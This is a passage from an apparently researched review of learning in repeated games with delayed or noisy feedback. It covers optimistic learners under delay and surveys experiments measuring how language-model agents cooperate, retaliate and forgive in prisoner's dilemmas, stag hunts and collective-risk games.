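Delay matters more in games where each learner's adjustment gives the other a reason to change again. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Standard no-regret learners overshoot the equilibrium by more and more. "Optimistic" learners avoid this by counting the latest reward one extra time, as a forecast of the next one.

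*Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2025) proved that a one-round delay removes this advantage. If rewards arrive m rounds late and the learners count the latest one n extra times, the swings grow at a rate proportional to m − n + 1/2, and shrink if this is negative.

| Delay m | Extra weight n | m − n + 1/2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | Swings grow |
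| 0 | 1 | −1/2 | Learners settle |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | Swings grow |
| 10 | 1 | 9 1/2 | Swings grow much faster |
| 10 | 11 | −1/2 | Learners settle |

Each extra count moves the forecast about one round ahead if rewards change smoothly. The first m counts bring the old reward up to date, and one more predicts the next round. The proof of instability doesn't restrict strategies to valid probabilities, but simulations that did gave the same result. With a delay of 10, regret stayed high and oscillated for every weight tested up to 9, but settled at a low level for weights of 11, 13 and 15.

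With n = m + 1, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the learners converge in a broad class of zero-sum games, and that their combined regret stays below a fixed limit in any game with finitely many actions. But they learn more slowly, because the learning rate must be smaller by a factor of (m + 1)(m + 2)/2, which is 66 for a delay of 10. The limit on regret grows by the same factor. The method also assumes that everyone uses it and knows the delay, which must be constant.

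This reduces instability but does not promote cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fixed limit on the learners' combined regret also puts a fixed limit on the expected number of times they cooperate, however long they play, and better prediction lets them reach mutual defection sooner.

### Learners designed to cooperate

A learning-aware agent estimates how its own move will change what its partner learns, and takes this into account in its own learning. In the worked example at the start of this section, such an agent would have counted B's later switch to defection as a disadvantage of defecting. Late feedback should make this harder, because B responds to a move only after receiving its reward, and by then A has made further moves that also affect B. If the agent's model of B assumes the wrong delay, the agent could attribute B's change of behaviour to the wrong move, an error similar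 to the one the unlabelled rewards caused.

Designers can also add a bonus for certain behaviour on top of the payoffs, which researchers call an intrinsic reward. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) tested this with learners that were unsure how far their interests agreed. Without a reputation system, the bonus raised average cooperation significantly in every environment. With one, the results were mixed, and the bonus lowered cooperation in the more competitive environments, where at least half the population were agents added to steer the others towards cooperation. The learners' uncertainty was about the game's payoffs, so the experiments don't show how the bonus would work when agents misread each other's moves or learn of them late.

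## What language-model agents do in noisy and delayed dilemmas

Researchers have tested dozens of language models in repeated dilemmas, so the results below are mostly measurements on AI systems, unlike nearly everything above. Language-model agents don't follow a fixed rule, and in most experiments they neither update a table of values nor copy the agent that earned the most. Several of the experiments add some kind of noise, but none varies how late the agents' information is.

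### How a language model plays a repeated game

A program prompts the model for one move at a time. The prompt in Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, is typical. It describes the payoffs in words, states that the game has ten rounds, lists both players' moves so far and requests a choice between two options with arbitrary names, such as J and F. After each round, the program adds a line to the history and prompts the model again.

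Because the model's weights stay fixed, the amount of history in the prompt limits which strategies the agent can play. Affonso's agents saw the whole game. The agents in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) saw up to 20 past rounds, and those in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) saw only the last one. An agent that sees only the last round can't play tit for two tats, because it can't tell a first defection from a second.

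A single new line of history can change a language model's next move, so a delay of a few rounds could affect it much more than it would affect the slow Q-learners described earlier.

The wording of a game can affect an agent's choices as much as the history of play. In a bluffing game in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), rewording raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8% to about 65%, while a Claude Haiku model's rate stayed near 59%. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large on ten-round dilemmas in English and Vietnamese, and found that the language sometimes made as much difference as the choice of model.

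The software around the model can also distort the results. Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected their first release because a limit on answer length made some models return nothing, and the program silently substituted a fixed move. In the log, these moves looked like the models' own. In valid answers, the models cooperated 89% to 95% of the time in a 15-round prisoner's dilemma whose length they did not know.

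### Strategies written in advance, with 10% errors

The main evidence on random errors comes from experiments in which the model writes a complete strategy before the game and makes no decisions during it. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis et al., 2025) introduced this method, using ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated it with four newer models.

Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain English and then turned them into Python programs. The programs played 1,000-round matches with the standard payoffs. In the noisy condition, each move had a 10% chance of flipping (an action error). Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 agents, four of each type. Types that earned more tended to replace the others until only one type remained.

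The table shows how often the aggressive or the cooperative type took over, averaged over three prompt styles. The neutral type took over in the remaining runs. The figures for the two older models come from Willis and colleagues.

| Model that wrote the strategies | Aggressive takes over, no noise | Aggressive takes over, 10% errors | Cooperative takes over, no noise | Cooperative takes over, 10% errors |
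|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 15% | 22% | 46% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 23% | 47% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6% | 23% | 56% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 27% | 45% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 32% | 48% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 33% | 42% | 34% |

If all three types earned the same, each would take over the population a third of the time by chance. Without noise, aggression does much worse than that, because the other strategies retaliate against it and cooperate almost fully among themselves. With noise, it wins closer to a third of the time. The errors seem to remove most of the advantage of cooperating without giving aggression much of an advantage. When Zúñiga Bolívar started the populations with eight aggressive agents out of twelve, aggression would have won 67% of the time by chance. It won 32% to 53% of the time without noise, depending on the model,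 and 59% to 70% with noise.

The likely reason is that retaliation punishes accidental defections as well as deliberate ones. The matches last 1,000 rounds, and at this error rate, two tit-for-tat players that start out cooperating would cooperate only about 55% of the time after just ten.

Zúñiga Bolívar's results provide no good evidence that newer models write strategies that withstand errors better. Zúñiga Bolívar measures robustness by how much noise reduces cooperative takeovers. The reduction is 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference that Zúñiga Bolívar notes is not statistically significant. The measure is also poor because, without noise, the neutral strategies cooperate nearly as much as the cooperative ones, so a neutral takeover is hardly a failure. Aggressive takeovers are a better guide to whether cooperation survives, and noise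 increases them by 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 12 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The prompt also affects the results in this kind of experiment. With no noise, aggressive strategies written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 took over in 2% of runs under the most direct prompt, and in 23% when the model first criticised and rewrote its strategies. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, describing the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation raised the figure from 2% to 24%.

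*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) applied the protocol to four Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1). In the earlier comparison, models from each company had turned their own strategies into code, so a difference in programming skill could look like a difference in willingness to cooperate. This time GPT-5.4 Mini turned all the strategies into code. The paper's two hypotheses concerned games without noise. With the direct prompt, aggressive strategies took over in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and four of the six differences between laboratories were statistically significant. The cooperative type won most often in 6 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, or 9 of the 12 in a check with a different translator. Many of those contests were near-ties between cooperative and neutral strategies, so small changes in the code could decide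 them.

For the noisy games, the Chinese models wrote separate strategies that took noise into account. The models in the earlier studies probably did too, since those studies used the same protocol. If so, the table above compares two sets of programs, and the models could have written more forgiving rules for the noisy games. They still lost most of their advantage over aggression.

None of this shows how the same models would respond to a partner's mistake while playing. Payne and Alloui-Cros combined the two approaches by letting models choose every move in an evolutionary tournament. Twenty-four agents, including classic strategies such as tit for tat, played each other in five phases, and successful types multiplied between phases. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament, and the prompt stated that chance.

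In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash exploited cooperative partners and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini cooperated far more, even where doing so greatly lowered their payoffs. Claude 3 Haiku, which entered only the last tournament, was the most willing to resume cooperation after a defection. In the conditions the paper calls noisy, a random player took part or kept re-entering the population, but no agent's own moves were flipped. Each tournament was run only once, so some of the differences in which agents survived may be due to luck.

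### Retaliation and forgiveness while playing

Affonso gives the most detailed figures on how models respond to a partner's last move. The study covers 25 models and 38 games, and its conditional rates pool all ten games it classes as cooperation games, including prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games. In the next table, the first two columns of figures are Affonso's. The last column is calculated, and shows how often two copies of the model would cooperate in the long run if they kept responding at these rates. This long-run rate is q/(1 − p + q), where p is the probability that a model cooperates after its partner cooperates and q is the probability that it cooperates after its partner defects.

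| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects | Long-run cooperation between two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 1% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 21% |
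| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1% |

Most of these models retaliate against almost every defection. After a mistake, two generous tit-for-tat players that forgive a third of defections retaliate twice on average, but a pair that forgave at Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 4.5% would retaliate about 21 times. Most of these games lasted only ten rounds, so such a pair would usually not recover before the end. Affonso suggests that the Claude models' forgiveness keeps one defection from leading to permanent mutual defection, which may be true in a long game.

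Affonso also describes the Gemini 3 models as holding grudges, in the manner of grim trigger, but the figures don't establish this. An agent that never cooperates after a defection could be playing grim trigger or ordinary tit for tat, because the two differ only when the partner starts cooperating again. A researcher could tell them apart by scripting a partner that defects once and then always cooperates, and checking whether the model ever returns to cooperation.

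The long-run figures are low partly because the models sometimes defect after cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 7% of the time. Some of these defections may be deliberate, but they affect a partner much as action errors would. The response rates may also be imprecise. The larger and newer models in the table (the two Claude models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. No one has checked the long-run figures by having copies of these models play hundreds of rounds.

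The models also differed in the last round. The game had a known end, so a defection in round ten could bring no retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of cases up to round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 started at close to 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso interprets this as the model valuing cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may simply not reason backwards from the end. A simpler description is that Claude keeps reciprocating as it did in earlier rounds. Two copies that responded at the rates in the table would cooperate about 59% of the time by round ten, close to the observed 57%.

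These habits do not carry over from one model to the next. Across the cooperation games, the cooperation rate was 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini, 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano and 48.4% for GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%. Payne and Alloui-Cros's description of OpenAI models as cooperative and Gemini models as ruthless therefore no longer held within a generation or two.

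### Corrupted reports in a stag hunt

A false report in the prisoner's dilemma can only provoke retaliation, but in a stag hunt it can also persuade a willing agent that cooperating is hopeless. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of up to five agents running on the same model. In the main setting, each agent that chose stag earned 4 if at least three of the five did so and nothing otherwise, while choosing hare always earned 2. The agents chose one after another and could read the earlier choices, each with a one-sentence justification.

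The researchers secretly designated some agents as corrupted. The program recorded and carried out the opposite of whatever these agents chose, and the model wrote a new justification to match. Unlike random noise, this reversed the same agents' choices every time. It is closer to an action error than to a misreading, because the public record shows what was played.

The seven models were DeepSeek V3.2, ERNIE 5.0, GLM-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. The hunt succeeded 97% of the time when one of the five agents had its choice inverted, but only 12% of the time when four did. Most of this drop comes from the inversion itself, not from agents choosing to cooperate less. The hunt needs three stag choices, so if all five agents choose stag, it succeeds with two inversions but fails with three. With four inversions, it can succeed only if at least two of the inverted agents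 originally chose hare. Based on the agents' original choices, the hunt would still have succeeded 78% of the time in the four-inversion case.

The agents mostly remained willing to choose stag, but they did respond to the reports they read. When the share of stags among the visible reports was ten percentage points higher, an agent was about five points more likely to choose stag. About 83% of the time, the agents' choices matched a simple rule that chooses stag when the share of stags in the current round's reports is high enough, which with these payoffs means about 39%. Llama 3.1 8B's choices matched the rule only 62% of the time.

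The games lasted four rounds at most, which leaves little time for trust to erode. Groups of five had no matching games without corruption, so the experiment can't show how much the first corrupted agent reduced willingness to cooperate. Because the program changed both the report and the action, the experiment also can't show how much agents responded to misleading information alone. A version that falsified reports but left actions unchanged would isolate that effect and come much closer to the perception errors that cause contrite tit for tat to fail. Liu and colleagues leave this for future work.

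### Contributing to avert a disaster

An agent could cooperate often while largely ignoring its partners and the stakes. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) looks for this behavior in a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, a fair share of 20 each, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. If players care only about average payoff, the group does best by contributing nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120 units in total when p is above one half.

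The researchers ran 3,950 games. In some, six copies of a model played together. In others, one model played with five scripted partners that always gave nothing or always gave 4 units. The table shows the average number of units a player contributed over a whole game.

| Model | Copies, no risk | Copies, 10% or 90% risk | Copies reach the target | Partners give nothing | Partners always give 4 |
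|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 98% | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 70% | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 2% | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 100% | 30.7 | 32.9 |

Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk. Those contributions helped nobody, so they cannot have come from caution or concern for the others. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, contributions at zero risk fell to almost nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and to 4.8 units for Qwen3-235B, but hardly changed for Grok 4.20. Under this instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna also distinguished a low risk from a high one, contributing 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

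The models often calculated better than they played. When asked separately, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which of two plans had the higher payoff at a given risk, yet in play they contributed about the same amount at every risk above zero. Great caution might explain this, but their contributions at zero risk are harder to explain that way.

The title *Cooperation Without Adaptation* slightly overstates the case, because the type of scripted partner explained most of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok 4.20. But some of this adaptation is very simple. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed about as much as it would have by giving 2 units a round until the target was either met or out of reach, which takes about six rounds with either kind of scripted partner. Qwen3-235B contributed more when its partners gave nothing, and both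 it and Grok 4.20 kept contributing after the outcome was settled. The program did not display the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of these wasted contributions.

This game had no random errors, but it shows how fragile an exact agreement can be. Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so groups of its copies almost always fell short. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Random errors would have a similar effect. If each payment had a 1% chance of getting lost, a group that aimed for exactly 120 units would miss the target in about 45% of games unless someone made up the difference. Groups that overpay, as Grok 4.20's did, would still reach it, but they would waste most of what they were protecting.

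Huynh and colleagues also used the measured payoffs to simulate operators that copy whichever model earned more. The population adapts only by replacing models, since no model changes its behaviour. In a population of six, where everyone plays in one group, the simulation favoured Qwen3-235B, because the player that contributes least in any group earns most. At 90% risk, the selected populations reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30, where groups form at random, the simulation favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

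### How their responses compare with people's

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared nine open-weight models with people who had played a large networked prisoner's dilemma. Each agent chose one action for all its neighbours in the network. Mutual cooperation earned 7 per neighbour, defecting against a cooperator earned 10, and any other outcome earned nothing. The models varied widely in how much they cooperated, and a version of Llama 4 came closest to the human average.

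On a grid of 625 players, people cooperated 37% of the time on average and Llama 4 agents 29%. In both groups, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. Cooperation rates varied much less among individual agents than among people, with standard deviations of 7 and 17 percentage points respectively.

Conditional cooperation describes how a player's chance of cooperating depends on how many neighbours cooperated in the previous round. For people, the relationship was roughly linear, with different slopes after cooperating and after defecting. The Llama 4 agents' responses were often steeper and were not linear. On the grid, agents that had just defected were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated, the opposite of the human pattern. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some responses closer to the human ones but didn't remove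 the mismatch. This is a crude form of noise, because the other agents' moves were still carried out and reported accurately.

People also cooperate less when they can't expect to meet the same partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared people with five small open models on this effect. People's cooperation fell from 56% with a fixed partner to 29% with changing partners. Gemma 7B's fell only from 93% to 88%, Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions, and Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini MoE cooperated more with changing partners. The evidence is weak because it comes from a school project without statistical tests, and the prompt told the models to act as human decision-makers. But it fits the results of the collective-risk game, where models often kept to a default when the incentives changed.

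### Whether these agents would swing

In Huberman and Glance's equation, old information makes a group oscillate only if its agents cut their contributions as others contribute more, with a slope below −1. The reciprocating models in Affonso's games instead cooperate more when others cooperate. Claude Opus 4.6 is 88 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, a slope of about +0.9. After a mistake, such agents take turns retaliating, as tit-for-tat players do, but by this test a delay alone would not make a group of them oscillate. The stag-hunt agents also cooperated more when they saw more cooperation, with a slope of about +0.5.

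GPT-5.6 Luna comes closer to the dangerous kind of response. It contributed about 20 units when its partners each did the same and 4.5 when they each gave 40. The average slope between those points is about −0.8, which is not quite steep enough to be dangerous. But if most of the fall happens within a narrow part of that range, the slope there could easily be below −1. The Llama 4 agents on the grid also responded in the wrong direction after defecting, although their overall level of cooperation settled.

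All these estimates are for agents with current information. A model told that its information is five rounds old might discount it, wait, or treat it as current, and the slope would then be different. The server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues did use old status reports, but it posed a capacity-sharing problem, with delays of at most two rounds.

To test delay directly, researchers could have copies of one model play prisoner's dilemmas with the standard payoffs and a 99% chance of another round, and reveal each round's moves one, two, five or ten rounds late. Agents should see the same number of past rounds at every delay, so that only the age of the information changes, and the reports should include round numbers in only half of the games. After fifty rounds, the researchers would flip one move. If the agents reciprocate and use the round numbers, retaliation should recur at intervals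 equal to the delay. Without the numbers, some models may blame the wrong move and never return to cooperation. The researchers could then put ten copies in a public-goods game with the same delays and look for swings in contributions whose period grows with the delay. Repeating everything with a 5% chance of a flipped move, and separately with a 5% chance of a false report, would show whether noise damps those swings or makes cooperation collapse. Each condition would need at least thirty runs of a few hundred rounds, and researchers would have to repeat the whole experiment for every new model.
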